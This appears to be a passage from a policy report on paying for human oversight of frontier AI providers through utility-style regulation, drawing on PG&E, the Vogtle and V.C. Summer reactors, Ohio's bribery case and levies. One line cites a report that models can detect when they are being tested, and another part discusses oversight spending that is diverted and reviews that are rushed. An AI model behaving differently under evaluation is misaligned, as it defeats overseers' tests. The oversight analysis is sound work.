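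Equipment may sometimes be the better choice. *Risk-Cost Tradeoffs in Power Sector Wildfire Prevention*, an earlier version of the study, found that burying lines was better value than clearing trees because it ends the risk permanently. Buried lines may also have fewer outages in storms. The estimates per building leave out deaths and smoke, and including them would make every method look more worthwhile.

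In December 2025 California's commission tightened its rules for burying power lines. Energy Central (2025) reports that a project's benefits must at least equal its costs, that it must outperform the alternatives, and that the work will face audits. It is too early to tell how well the rules will work. Much will depend on whether the commission counts only the risk that remains after fast-trip settings, since a project that otherwise looks worthwhile may not be once those settings have reduced the line's risk.

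### Reactors that failed or overran

A large construction project can be worth finishing at every stage and still be a mistake as a whole. Suppose a reactor will be worth $20 billion to customers and is expected to cost $14 billion. After spending the $14 billion, the company finds it needs another $10 billion. Finishing makes sense, because $10 billion now buys a reactor worth $20 billion, but nobody would have approved the project at $24 billion. If customers bear the overrun, the company has little reason to admit early that costs are rising.

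South Carolina's Base Load Review Act of 2007 let utilities charge customers for reactors before they were finished. Customers of South Carolina Electric & Gas began paying in 2009 for two new reactors at the V.C. Summer plant. On 31 July 2017, the company and its partner, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, abandoned the reactors. They had spent $9 billion, according to News From The States. The next day, the parent company of South Carolina Electric & Gas said it would seek another $5 billion from customers over 60 years, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

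Utility Dive noted at the time that the law made the company hard to punish. The law treated costs as prudent once the commission had approved the construction plan, so the commission had little left to decide in its usual review after the fact. The legislature later repealed the law, and a lawsuit by customers led to a settlement worth up to $2 billion in lower future bills (ENR, *Power Plant Project Failure*). Santee Cooper has no private shareholders to share the loss, and its customers will keep paying for the abandoned reactors until at least 2032.

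Georgia finished its two reactors, at Plant Vogtle, but they cost about $35 billion in all. The commission had authorised $14 billion in 2009. Georgia Power, one of several owners, expected to spend more than $10.7 billion on its share, though the commission had earlier deemed $7.3 billion reasonable (DeFeo, 2023, *Georgia PSC signs off on agreement to raise rates*).

Georgia's commission reviewed the project every six months but did not settle the remaining questions about whether the spending was prudent until workers were loading fuel into the second reactor. In August 2023 Georgia Power agreed to drop about $2.6 billion of its claim. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023) made the agreement final on 19 December. The agreement let the company charge customers almost $7.6 billion, which adds $8.95 a month to the average household's bill, according to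 Capitol Beat's *Georgia PSC approves agreement on Plant Vogtle costs* (2023). Customers had already paid around $4 billion during construction, according to *Dereliction of Duty* (2023), an attack on the decision by the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy.

Georgia's prudence review worked better than South Carolina's advance approval. Shareholders paid most of what Georgia Power spent beyond the $7.3 billion, and customers at least got two working reactors. But the review came after the money was spent, so the commission could only decide how to split the cost between shareholders and customers.

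### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because they profit from it. The state can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians get votes and campaign money in return. A few companies each gain a great deal from such rules, so they organise to obtain them, while millions of customers each lose too little for most of them to spend time even learning about the rules.

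Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States where farmers had more trucks tended to allow heavier ones. So did states where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks threatened them less.

Ohio's House Bill 6, passed in 2019, followed Stigler's logic closely. It included a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants (Woolston, 2025, *FirstEnergy Must Pay $250M In Ohio Bribery Scandal Fallout*), or about $110 per Ohio resident, spread over several years. The utility FirstEnergy stood to benefit. The bribery scheme behind the law cost about $60 million, so each dollar spent on it bought more than $20 of public money. In 2023 a federal jury convicted Larry Householder, the former speaker of the Ohio House, of leading the scheme.

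In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company belonging to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became head of the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. Prosecutors charged Randazzo, who pleaded not guilty and died in 2024 before trial.

FirstEnergy's customers paid a charge called the Distribution Modernization Rider from 2017 to 2019. The Ohio Supreme Court struck it down in 2019 because the commission had not made sure that the company would spend the money on modernising its network. On 19 November 2025 the commission found that FirstEnergy's three Ohio utilities had broken state law and ordered them to pay $250.7 million (PUCO, 2025). The utilities had used customers' money to subsidise an affiliate that generated electricity outside the commission's control, according to a finding quoted in the Ohio Environmental Council's *OEC Statement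 on PUCO $250 million penalty against First Energy* (2025).

Ohio repaired the damage slowly and incompletely. Regulators ordered a $250 million penalty against FirstEnergy more than five years after Householder's indictment (Evans 2025, *Ohio regulators order $250 million penalty against FirstEnergy*). A later settlement replaced the fines with larger refunds and returned $249 million to customers. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the public office that represents household customers, had called for $544 million (*OCC's Five-Year Fight Pays Off*). The law's subsidies for old coal plants lasted until 2025.

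A less serious case in California also involved a company's private dealings with its regulator. In emails that came out in 2014, PG&E asked the commission to change the judges in a rate case. Insurance Journal (2015) reports that the commission's former president and another commissioner withdrew from the San Bruno penalty case after the emails came out.

A rule that benefits a company can still serve the public. States with many farm trucks may have had good reason to let them carry more. In the San Bruno case, CPUC staff proposed a penalty of $2.25 billion, to be spent on safety work, and warned that a higher one could make the gas system less safe (CPUC, 2013). That limit helped PG&E, but a company needs to be able to raise money to replace its pipes. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test for capture, in which critics should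 show that a policy departs from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused this. House Bill 6 meets that test, but a lenient penalty on its own does not. By the same standard, an AI provider's support for expensive safety tests would not prove capture, even if the tests kept smaller rivals out.

Regulators seem to resist companies more when customers can vote them out. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that household electricity prices were lower in states where voters elect the commissioners. But Georgia's elected commissioners unanimously approved the Vogtle agreement, so elections don't guarantee resistance. Elections may also fail to protect human oversight, because a commissioner who wins votes by keeping prices down has a reason to cut the oversight budget.

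### What the regulator cannot see

In most of these cases, the company knew more than the regulator about what the work should cost. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, whose main book on the subject is *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), built their theory of regulation on this gap. In their model, a company's cost is

C = β − e

Here β is what the work would cost if managers made no special effort to save money, and e is what their effort saves. The commission can read the cost, C, in the accounts, but it sees neither β nor e. If a job costs $90 million, the commission cannot tell whether the job was hard and the managers worked to keep costs down, or the job was easy and they did not bother.

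Suppose an AI provider's monitoring would cost either $100 million or $80 million a year before any savings, with equal chances, and only the provider knows which. Saving e million dollars takes effort that its managers count as a loss of (e²/40) million dollars. If the provider keeps a share b of each dollar it saves, it will save 20b million dollars. The commission has to pay enough for a provider with the higher cost to break even.

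| Share of savings the provider keeps | Payment if β is $100 million | Payment if β is $80 million | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (customers pay the actual cost) | $100 million | $80 million | $90 million |
| Half | $92.5 million | $82.5 million | $87.5 million |
| All (a fixed payment) | $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |

When customers pay the provider's actual cost, its managers don't cut costs. A fixed payment leads them to cut costs as far as is worthwhile, but a provider with an easier job (the lower β) then makes a $20 million profit because the commission doesn't know how easy the job is. Customers pay less than under either arrangement when they and the provider share the savings.

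Laffont and Tirole showed that a regulator can do better by offering a choice of contracts. In the example, the commission could offer either a fixed payment of just over $70 million or full repayment of costs. A provider with the lower β would take the fixed payment, cut its spending to $60 million and put in effort worth $10 million. A provider with the higher β would lose money on the fixed payment, so it would choose repayment. The average payment falls to about $85 million, and the commission learns the provider's β from its choice.

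All this assumes that spending less on monitoring doesn't make it worse. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a regulator who cannot verify quality may have to weaken the reward for cutting costs and pass more of the cost on to customers. That would reduce the temptation to skimp, as PG&E's auditors believed the company had done, but increase the risk of a bill like Vogtle's.

Ignorance explains less of what happened in Ohio, where bribes could have worked on well-informed officials too. But secrecy makes a friendly regulator more valuable to a company. In a 1991 article on capture, Laffont and Tirole considered a regulator who sometimes learns that a company's costs are low and can hide this from the public. The company would pay the regulator up to the amount of profit that silence protects. In the example, silence is worth $20 million to the company under a fixed payment and nothing when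 customers pay the actual cost. The threat of capture is therefore another reason to charge customers the actual cost.

### How the failures would change with AI

With a separate balancing account, a commission could trace the money for AI reviewers more easily than California traced PG&E's, but it still would not know whether the reviewers had really checked anything. If the provider pressed them to finish an hour's review in five minutes, an auditor would still find the whole budget spent on their wages.

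Until 2007, PG&E managers received bonuses if their crews reported fewer gas leaks, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. After the bonuses ended, the company had to inspect its whole local network again, and the number of serious leaks that crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold. Crews had apparently missed or ignored most of the serious leaks during earlier inspections.

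A second crew could find the leaks because gas escapes whether or not anyone reports it. Planting known faults in the material AI reviewers check would likewise expose careless checking, but not a failure to recognise unfamiliar dangers. Even with pipelines, the NTSB concluded that neither PG&E nor its regulators had measures good enough to judge whether the inspection programme worked. Diversion would therefore probably be worse in AI, because the provider could keep paying reviewers without the checking being done properly.

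Choosing the wrong safety measures would also be harder to correct in AI than in electricity. Warner and colleagues could compare fast-trip settings with buried lines because PG&E's equipment had started 4,266 fires in nine years. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, and good oversight should prevent one from accumulating. Smaller incidents would be an uncertain guide, as they were for nuclear plants. Without better evidence, a commission would struggle to refuse an expensive monitoring system that the provider wanted in its rate base. It also could not safely insist that the provider hire staff instead, because PG&E's best-value measure was automatic.

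Overspending on reviewers would be less harmful than overspending on reactors. If the invented provider's $1.7 billion of yearly review turned out to be useless, the commission could stop paying for it at the next rate case. It would have no half-finished plant as a reason to continue, and customers would not still be paying decades later. The provider's data centres are the larger risk, because they could become obsolete before customers had paid for them.

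Capture could be worse with an AI monopoly than with an electric utility. If one provider served the whole country, the commission would depend on that provider for much of its knowledge of the technology, and many of the experts the commission might hire would have worked there. The provider would also have far more money than FirstEnergy. The House Bill 6 scheme cost $60 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight hours at its third-quarter 2026 revenue.

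A public office represented Ohio's customers and pressed the commission for years. An office representing an AI provider's customers might want the oversight charge cut, so people who aren't customers but are at risk from the AI would need their own advocate. That advocate would need a legal right to see the provider's records and its correspondence with the commission. In California, the city of San Bruno had to sue the commission to get its emails with PG&E.

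## Proposals to regulate frontier AI providers as utilities

Since 2023, legal scholars, economists, journalists and at least one member of Congress have drawn on utility law to propose rules for AI companies. Most of them want to restrain companies they think already have too much power. To pass the cost of human oversight on to customers, a provider needs permission to include that cost in its prices and some protection from rivals that skip oversight. Few of the proposals offer that protection, and some would weaken the protection providers have now.

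### What the proposals mean by a utility

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in 2026 that he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". He was describing a way of selling AI in which customers pay for the amount they use. Charging by use doesn't limit the price, oblige the company to serve everyone or keep competitors out.

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) quotes the remark and notes that commentators in Reuters and the socialist magazine Jacobin have also suggested treating AI as a utility. Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, uses the term for a body of law that has covered banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses, as well as electricity and water. Lawmakers never had a strict test for what counted as a utility. Utilities usually provide a service that other businesses need and face limited competition, for example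 because of natural monopoly or the cost of switching suppliers.

Sitaraman writes that utility law has served many goals, including reliable service, fair prices, universal access and the prevention of "destructive competition". The last goal comes closest to the protection from competition that oversight funding needs. If AI companies dismissed their reviewers to win a price war, a regulator could reasonably call that destructive. But utility law was never a single package, and a legislature could adopt the rules on fair prices and universal access without limiting competition.

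The proposals also differ in which part of the industry they would regulate. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that uses OpenAI's models, which run in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia. Most human oversight happens where companies train or use models, so rules for chips and cloud computing would affect it only indirectly.

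### Price control and quality standards

Of these proposals, Vipra and Korinek's (2023) is the closest to the regulatory bargain. They thought that if frontier models became important enough to the economy, regulators might require companies to hold a licence to provide them commercially. The licence would carry conditions on safety, prices and quality of service. Regulators could cap a provider's prices or revenue based on its costs or rate of return. They could also audit models for safety and publish a list of harms for which a company would lose its licence.

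Under such a cap, customers would pay for oversight only if the regulator counted it as a cost. The invented AI provider needs $34 billion a year without human review and $35.7 billion with it. If the regulator capped its revenue at $34 billion and still required the review, the extra $1.7 billion would come out of the $4 billion return, reducing it from 10% of the rate base to 5.75%. Review would be easy to cut, and Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure for low caps can lead a company to invest too little or let quality decline.

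They did not propose an exclusive franchise. They wanted the market to stay contestable, meaning that new companies could realistically enter it, and thought regulators should not decide how many companies it has. A licence would keep out only companies that failed its conditions, but that might be enough to stop rivals from undercutting a provider by skipping oversight. If the rival in the $10 example needed a licence that required the same oversight, its costs would rise to $11 and it could no longer profitably charge $10.50.

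One of their suggested standards, that models be reliable and have few outages, could interfere with oversight. They propose it because some companies have withdrawn access arbitrarily, and they cite OpenAI, which in 2019 withdrew access to an early version of GPT-2 for fear that it would create misinformation. A reliability rule without an exception for safety would penalise a provider for stopping a system that its reviewers thought dangerous.

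*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 Jacobin essay by Matt Huber and Holly Buck, argues from both safety and economics. It cites OpenAI's finding that the company's models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and a report that new models can often detect when someone is testing them. Huber and Buck compare AI models to electric infrastructure and propose that large AI systems be "forced to provide reasonable rates and access". They also want a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI.

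A commission could count reviewers' wages when setting a reasonable rate. But price control and a duty to serve wouldn't stop customers from leaving for a cheaper provider. If the rules applied only to companies above a certain size, as Huber and Buck suggest, a small company could skip the oversight and undercut a large one until it grew past that size.

### Equal treatment and separation

Narechania and Sitaraman want to use utility law to make room for more competitors. Their first tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour those companies over other shippers. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers of AI built on it, so a company such as Google could no longer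 run a cloud business and also sell its own models.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest equal-access rules as an alternative where a company stays in both businesses. The company would have to serve every customer, with limited exceptions, at the same published prices. They suggest these rules for models, cloud services and, during shortages, chips. A regulator could also set the prices and include the cost of oversight in them. But they say the usual purpose of setting prices is to stop a powerful company from charging too much.

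Their interoperability rules would make it easier to change providers. A common programming interface, for example, would let a business move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one with less work. But easier switching could reduce the funding for oversight. In the $10 example, the careful provider could keep its full oversight budget only if its most loyal customer would pay at least $2.91 extra to stay. If easier switching cut the extra amount that customer would pay from $5 to $2.50, the provider could no longer raise the full budget.

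Narechania and Sitaraman expect competition to improve quality. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis program that has taken over its market, so its maker can charge more and spend less on accuracy. Hospitals would pay a competitor for accurate diagnoses, but they have less reason to pay for protecting outsiders.

Another of Narechania and Sitaraman's ideas would help oversight more directly. The law could hold cloud companies or model providers liable for what their customers did, which would give those companies a reason to screen customers. It could also require users to have a licence, which would restrict access to people with training. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that such duties might make it harder for new companies to enter the market. That would help fund oversight, especially if the duties applied to cloud companies that run downloaded models for others.

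*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) develops the equal-treatment rule for models and offers a draft law. Its main example is Windsurf, whose software helps programmers write code with various AI models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a coding product that competed with Windsurf's.

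Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law would forbid unjust or unreasonable discrimination among similar customers in price, speed or access. Its wording comes partly from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the Bell System. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) recommend a similar ban in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Neither proposal depends on there being only one provider. By one estimate that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

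Under the draft, a provider could raise its prices by 5% to pay for reviewers, but it would have to charge its own coding product the same as an independent one, so it couldn't use the oversight charge to weaken its customers' businesses. It could probably charge more for AI agents that need closer checking, because the draft requires equal treatment only of similar customers. But it might have trouble selling a model and human review as a compulsory package, because the draft forbids bundling a model with a product that isn't needed to supply it. A legislature could solve this by stating that required oversight is part of the service.

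The draft lets a provider refuse service to prevent fraud or respond to security incidents, so its safety staff could still cut off a dangerous customer. But it doesn't set an overall price level or protect a provider from competitors, so a careful company would face the same price competition as before.

Sitaraman also argues, in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024, with Alex Pascal), that utility-style regulation would strengthen national security by encouraging competition and preventing abuses of power. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, describes a March 2026 paper on what Congress might do if AI investment collapsed. The paper's options include utility-style regulation and a separation of businesses modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act, which kept ordinary banking apart from investment banking.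 A crash might make a franchise easier to grant, since the government would have fewer healthy companies to close or merge.

### Charters and bills in Congress

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, describes a National AI Charter Act in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). The act would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. As with national banks, the charter would bring constant federal supervision, safety rules and limits on which businesses the company could combine. The government would test models before release, as it tests nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

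A company that broke the terms or endangered the public would have to close, and its executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences. The act would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. It would also separate AI companies from the large technology companies and tax those companies on money made from people's data. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026) described the plan as a bill on 1 October, although Jayapal calls it a legislative framework.

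Any number of companies could hold a charter of this kind, unlike a utility franchise. Jayapal hopes it would let responsible alternatives to the big companies emerge. It would still protect a careful provider from the competitor it has most reason to fear, one that does no oversight. If every chartered company had to pay for the same checks, each could raise its prices to cover them without a commission's approval. Like a franchise, however, a charter would not apply to foreign companies that use free models.

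Other bills go less far. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Eleven had cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and undergo outside audits. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Complying with such rules would cost providers money, but the rules are safety mandates and do not regulate providers' prices.

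The public might support stronger measures. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation. They urge Democrats to adopt a programme that includes fair and universal access to AI, a traditional aim of utility law. They also want big technology companies to pay for the problems they create, starting with a yearly charge on data-centre developers for each megawatt-hour of electricity they use. The same principle could justify charging companies for the oversight of AI systems that endanger third parties.

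The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Main tools | Protection from rivals | How oversight costs could enter prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek, frontier models | Licences, price caps, quality standards, equal access | Only from unlicensed companies | Through the cap, if the regulator counts them |
| Narechania and Sitaraman, all layers | Separation, equal access, price setting, interoperability | None; meant to help rivals enter | Through price setting, where a regulator uses it |
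| Jacobin, large AI systems | Reasonable prices, access | None from these tools | Through prices that a regulator approves |
| Ramzanali and Rajan, models sold to other businesses | Equal treatment | None | Through the provider's own prices, as now |
| Jayapal in The Capitol Forum, all AI companies | Charters, testing before release, separation | Only from companies without a charter | Through market prices, because all pay for the same checks |

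None of the five proposals would make one company the only legal supplier. The two that require a licence or charter to operate would do the most for oversight funding.

### Whether price and quality control would hold AI back

Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly, and argue that utility regulation would be a mistake even if it were one. A single regulated company avoids the waste of building everything twice, but they think that waste is small compared with the benefits of competition. They write that OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025, and that by August a better one cost $1.25.

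Their main objection is that nobody can predict which research will succeed. Even leading scientists disagree about how to improve AI, so many companies have to make large bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that set quality standards for one company, or invited bids to build a model to its specifications, would have to choose a research direction in advance.

A rate case would make such bets hard to finance. Suppose a provider spends $2 billion on each of five research projects, and only one leads to a useful model. In a competitive market, the profit on that model might pay for all five. Under rate-of-return regulation with an allowed return of 10%, if the commission admitted only the useful model to the rate base, shareholders would earn $200 million a year on it and lose the $8 billion spent on the other projects. If the commission admitted all five, customers would pay for the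 failures and managers would have less reason to choose projects carefully.

Some market power may still help innovation. Goldstein and Salib draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through innovation. In Goldstein and Salib's summary, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from success. The frontier has roughly four companies, which may be close to that point because each can earn extra profit for a few months before others catch up. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the best policy might be to do nothing, at least for now.

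Temporary profits could also pay for human oversight without a franchise. But the provider would earn them just as it needed money to train its next model, and if it expected competitors to catch up within months, it would be tempted to spend everything on staying ahead.

Narechania and Sitaraman cite the internet as evidence against the claim that regulation slows innovation. Companies that carried internet traffic had to treat websites and other services equally, which helped many new businesses grow. A company that controls an essential service can also discourage investment in any business it might copy or crush. Ramzanali and Rajan add that this danger remains even if the leading company changes often. A company that leads for only a few months after each release may use that time to gain a lasting advantage over the businesses that depend on it.

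These replies are a stronger defense of equal access and separation than of a protected monopoly. Goldstein and Salib treat the two separately and say that proposals to increase competition fit their analysis better than managed monopoly does. The Bell System's history also supports their view, because inventors patented more in its fields once they could sell to its former customers.

A stronger answer is that slower progress might be partly desirable. Goldstein and Salib weigh innovation against high prices, poor quality and duplicated investment, but not against the harm a powerful model could do to outsiders. Vipra and Korinek suggest that it may be safer to slow the growth of models' abilities until someone can assess the risks. For people who think those risks are large, a few months' delay would be part of the regulation's purpose. But a protected monopoly could also be slow to improve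 its monitoring tools, and customers would lose the benefits of better models during every delay, even if it made no one safer.

Narechania and Sitaraman also object to waiting, because AI companies may use the time to entrench their economic and political power, which would make later regulation weaker or less likely. This is a good reason to adopt audits, equal treatment or licences early, but a weaker reason to create a monopoly early, because closing or merging today's providers would be difficult to undo if it proved a mistake. However, rivals also become harder to keep out with each year that a monopoly is delayed.

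### Valuing models that date within months

A commission that controlled prices would have to decide what a trained model was worth. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion to train one and the commission lets it recover the cost in equal amounts over five years. The table compares the amount left in the rate base with the cost of training an equally good model at that point, if that cost keeps halving every eight months.

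| Age of the model | Still in the rate base | Cost of training an equal one |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 8 months | $867 million | $500 million |
| 16 months | $733 million | $250 million |
| 2 years | $600 million | $125 million |
| 3 years | $400 million | $44 million |

After two years, customers would still owe almost five times what an equal model would then cost to train. A competitor that trained one at the lower price could easily win those customers. Goldstein and Salib imagine a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so a newcomer could soon build a competing line cheaply. The first railway could keep charging for its expensive track only if the law kept the newcomer out.

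The commission could instead value each model at the current cost of replacing it. In the Bluefield case, the water company wanted something similar because prices had risen since it built its system. An AI provider would oppose this because its $1 billion model would lose half its value in eight months, and investors would not fund it unless customers paid for the loss as depreciation.

A shorter write-off period would do this. Suppose the provider trains a new $1 billion model at the start of every year, with a 10% allowed return and an 8% cost of capital. The table shows the position after at least five years.

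| Write-off period | Models in the rate base at the start of the year | Customers' yearly payment | Shareholders' yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | $20 million |
| Five years | $3 billion | $1.3 billion | $60 million |

Depreciation is $1 billion a year in both cases. With the longer period, customers also pay a return on models that are mostly out of date, and shareholders earn three times the surplus they would with the shorter one, so the provider would have reason to tell the commission that its models last. A one-year period is better for human oversight because it gives the provider less reason to prefer training models to hiring reviewers. Data centres last longer, so they would still earn a return for years.

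The rule would need some flexibility for safety delays. If evaluators held a model back for six months, half of a one-year recovery period would pass before anyone used the model. The commission could start the period at release and cover the provider's financing costs during the delay, but the model would still have fewer months of commercial value left.

The commission would also have to decide which costs belonged to which model. Researchers may spend years on a method that improves several models, and a new model may reuse data and software from an old one. California regulators could not cleanly divide the cost of Bell's research between telephone customers and Western Electric, so they allowed half of it. An AI commission would probably make similarly rough divisions, and the provider would know best how to exploit them.

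Under a price cap, the commission doesn't have to value each model, but it must forecast costs. Suppose a unit costs $10 to supply, and the commission orders the price to fall from $10 to $5 over a year. If the cost falls to $2, the provider makes $3 on each unit. If it falls only to $7, the provider loses $2 on each, and reducing oversight would be one of the quickest ways to limit the loss. Vipra and Korinek recognised that rapid cost changes would make caps hard to set, and suggested as an alternative that the provider propose prices for a regulator to approve. The regulator would still need to judge whether those prices were fair.

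### Whether a commission could keep up

Lockwood (2024), an engineer in the AI infrastructure business, responds to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood complains that many policy papers rely on ideas that are six months out of date, a delay that may seem short to a government but is an eternity in AI. Utility regulation usually takes longer. California's accountants took about two years to examine Bell's licence contract, and the cost of training a given model could fall by seven eighths in that time.

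Narechania and Sitaraman answer that AI changes less than it appears to. New models arrive constantly, but the industry still depends on the same four layers, and lawmakers can already see many of the harms that concentration in those layers may cause. This is a good argument for separation and equal-access rules, which depend on who owns what and how companies treat their customers. It gives little support to price control, because a commission setting prices needs to know current costs.

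The tools also require different amounts of skill. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that separation is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to see whether a company is in a forbidden business. Equal treatment is harder, since someone has to compare the service that different customers receive. Setting prices would also require valuing models and forecasting costs. Judging whether human review works would be hardest, because it requires people who understand what the models can do, and separation would not provide such people.

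In 2023, Vanderbilt's policy centre proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service and a broader Technology Administration to hire such people and build up the government's own expertise. A commission could use that expertise to question a provider's figures and test its reviewers. Recruiting would be expensive, but utility customers commonly pay for their regulator. If 500 specialists cost $1 million each, a deliberately high figure, the total would be $500 million a year, or about 1.5% of the hypothetical provider's revenue requirement. Finding specialists independent of the provider would probably be harder than funding them.

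### The power of a protected provider

When Windsurf lost access to some of Anthropic's models, it could still offer its customers models from other companies. If the law allowed only one provider, a business that lost access would have no other provider to use. An equal-treatment rule and a duty to serve would therefore matter much more under a franchise than they do now.

Vipra and Korinek describe other dangers of concentration. A dominant company could use its monopoly profits to build more powerful models sooner, which might increase the risk that oversight is supposed to reduce. It might also buy so many chips and hire so many researchers that suppliers and staff had little choice but to accept its terms. If most of the economy relied on one model, a single fault could affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about political influence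 and control over what people read and hear.

Price control would reduce some of these dangers. A provider that could earn only its allowed return would have less spare profit to spend on a race to build stronger models, and a commission could refuse to let the provider recover the cost of projects the commission considered reckless. But the provider would still want to build more data centres, because they would enlarge its rate base. Price control also would not address the faults that all users of a single model would share.

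A monopoly would also make it harder for the regulator to use its strongest penalty, ordering an unsafe company to stop work. Vipra and Korinek's licence and Jayapal's charter both depend on the threat of such an order. If there were several providers, most customers of a closed one could move to another within days or weeks. Closing a sole provider would cut off every business that relied on AI, so the provider might reasonably doubt that the regulator would ever do it. Utility law has usually dealt with this problem by keeping the service running under new managers or owners, but that would not help if the danger came from the model itself. The government would need a safe older model ready to take over, which the sole provider would have to maintain and customers would have to pay for.

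## Levies, mandates and public bodies as other ways to pay

The licence that Vipra and Korinek proposed and the charter that Jayapal wants would make every provider pay for oversight without giving one company a monopoly. Governments could get a similar result by charging every provider and giving the money to a separate body, ordering every provider to do the oversight work itself, or hiring public staff and paying them from taxes. All three would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google free to compete.

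### A levy on every seller

In the $10 example, the careful provider lost customers because its rival did not pay the extra $1 for oversight. If the government instead collects $1 a unit from both companies, each has to charge at least $11, and the levy raises $100 on 100 units however customers divide between them. A separate body spends the money on evaluators, auditors or investigators. A levy of 1% on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $168 million in three months.

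The United States has used such charges for telephone service, gas research and nuclear waste.

| Levy | Rate | Yearly sum | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Service Fund | 38.8% of revenue from interstate and international calls (third quarter of 2026) | About $8 billion | Still running, at a rising rate |
| Gas Research Institute surcharge | About 1.5 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas (around 1990) | About $200 million at its height | Ended in 2004 |
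| Nuclear Waste Fund | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity | About $750 million | Collection stopped in 2014, with most of the money unspent |

The telephone levy replaced the cross-subsidies of the Bell System. When Congress opened the market in 1996, it ended the subsidies hidden in telephone prices and had companies pay openly into a fund for rural areas, poor households, schools and rural health care. The Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter. If N is the money the fund needs and R is the companies' revenue, then

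rate = N / ((R − N) × 0.99)

The commission subtracts N from R so that companies do not pay the levy on money they collect for the levy, and it assumes that 1% will go unpaid. In the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026), N is $2.003 billion and R is $7.222 billion, which gives a rate of 38.8%. Companies may add up to that percentage to the interstate part of a customer's bill. The rate would have been about 42% if the commission had not also used $125 million left over from earlier collections.

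The rate is high because the revenue behind it keeps shrinking. The levy falls on voice calls, although the fund now mostly supports broadband, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026* (2025). Revenue was $7.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces 2025 Q4 USC Contribution Factor* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 8% lower. The fund needed 7% less money, but the rate rose from 38.1% to 38.8%. It reached 42% in the next quarter, and Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) reports a further jump. If revenue fell to $6 billion and the fund still needed $2 billion, the rate would pass 50%.

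The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fund's constitutionality in 2025, but in October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the fund's rate for the last quarter of 2025. Clement (2026), in *Consumers’ Research versus Federal Communications Commission*, held for the court that Congress had never authorised the commission to create the private corporation that collects and pays out the money. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, note that the ruling directly affects only one quarter's rate, but its reasoning threatens the corporation, which has run the fund for nearly thirty years. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. A legislature that wanted a similar body for AI could avoid this problem by creating the body by statute.

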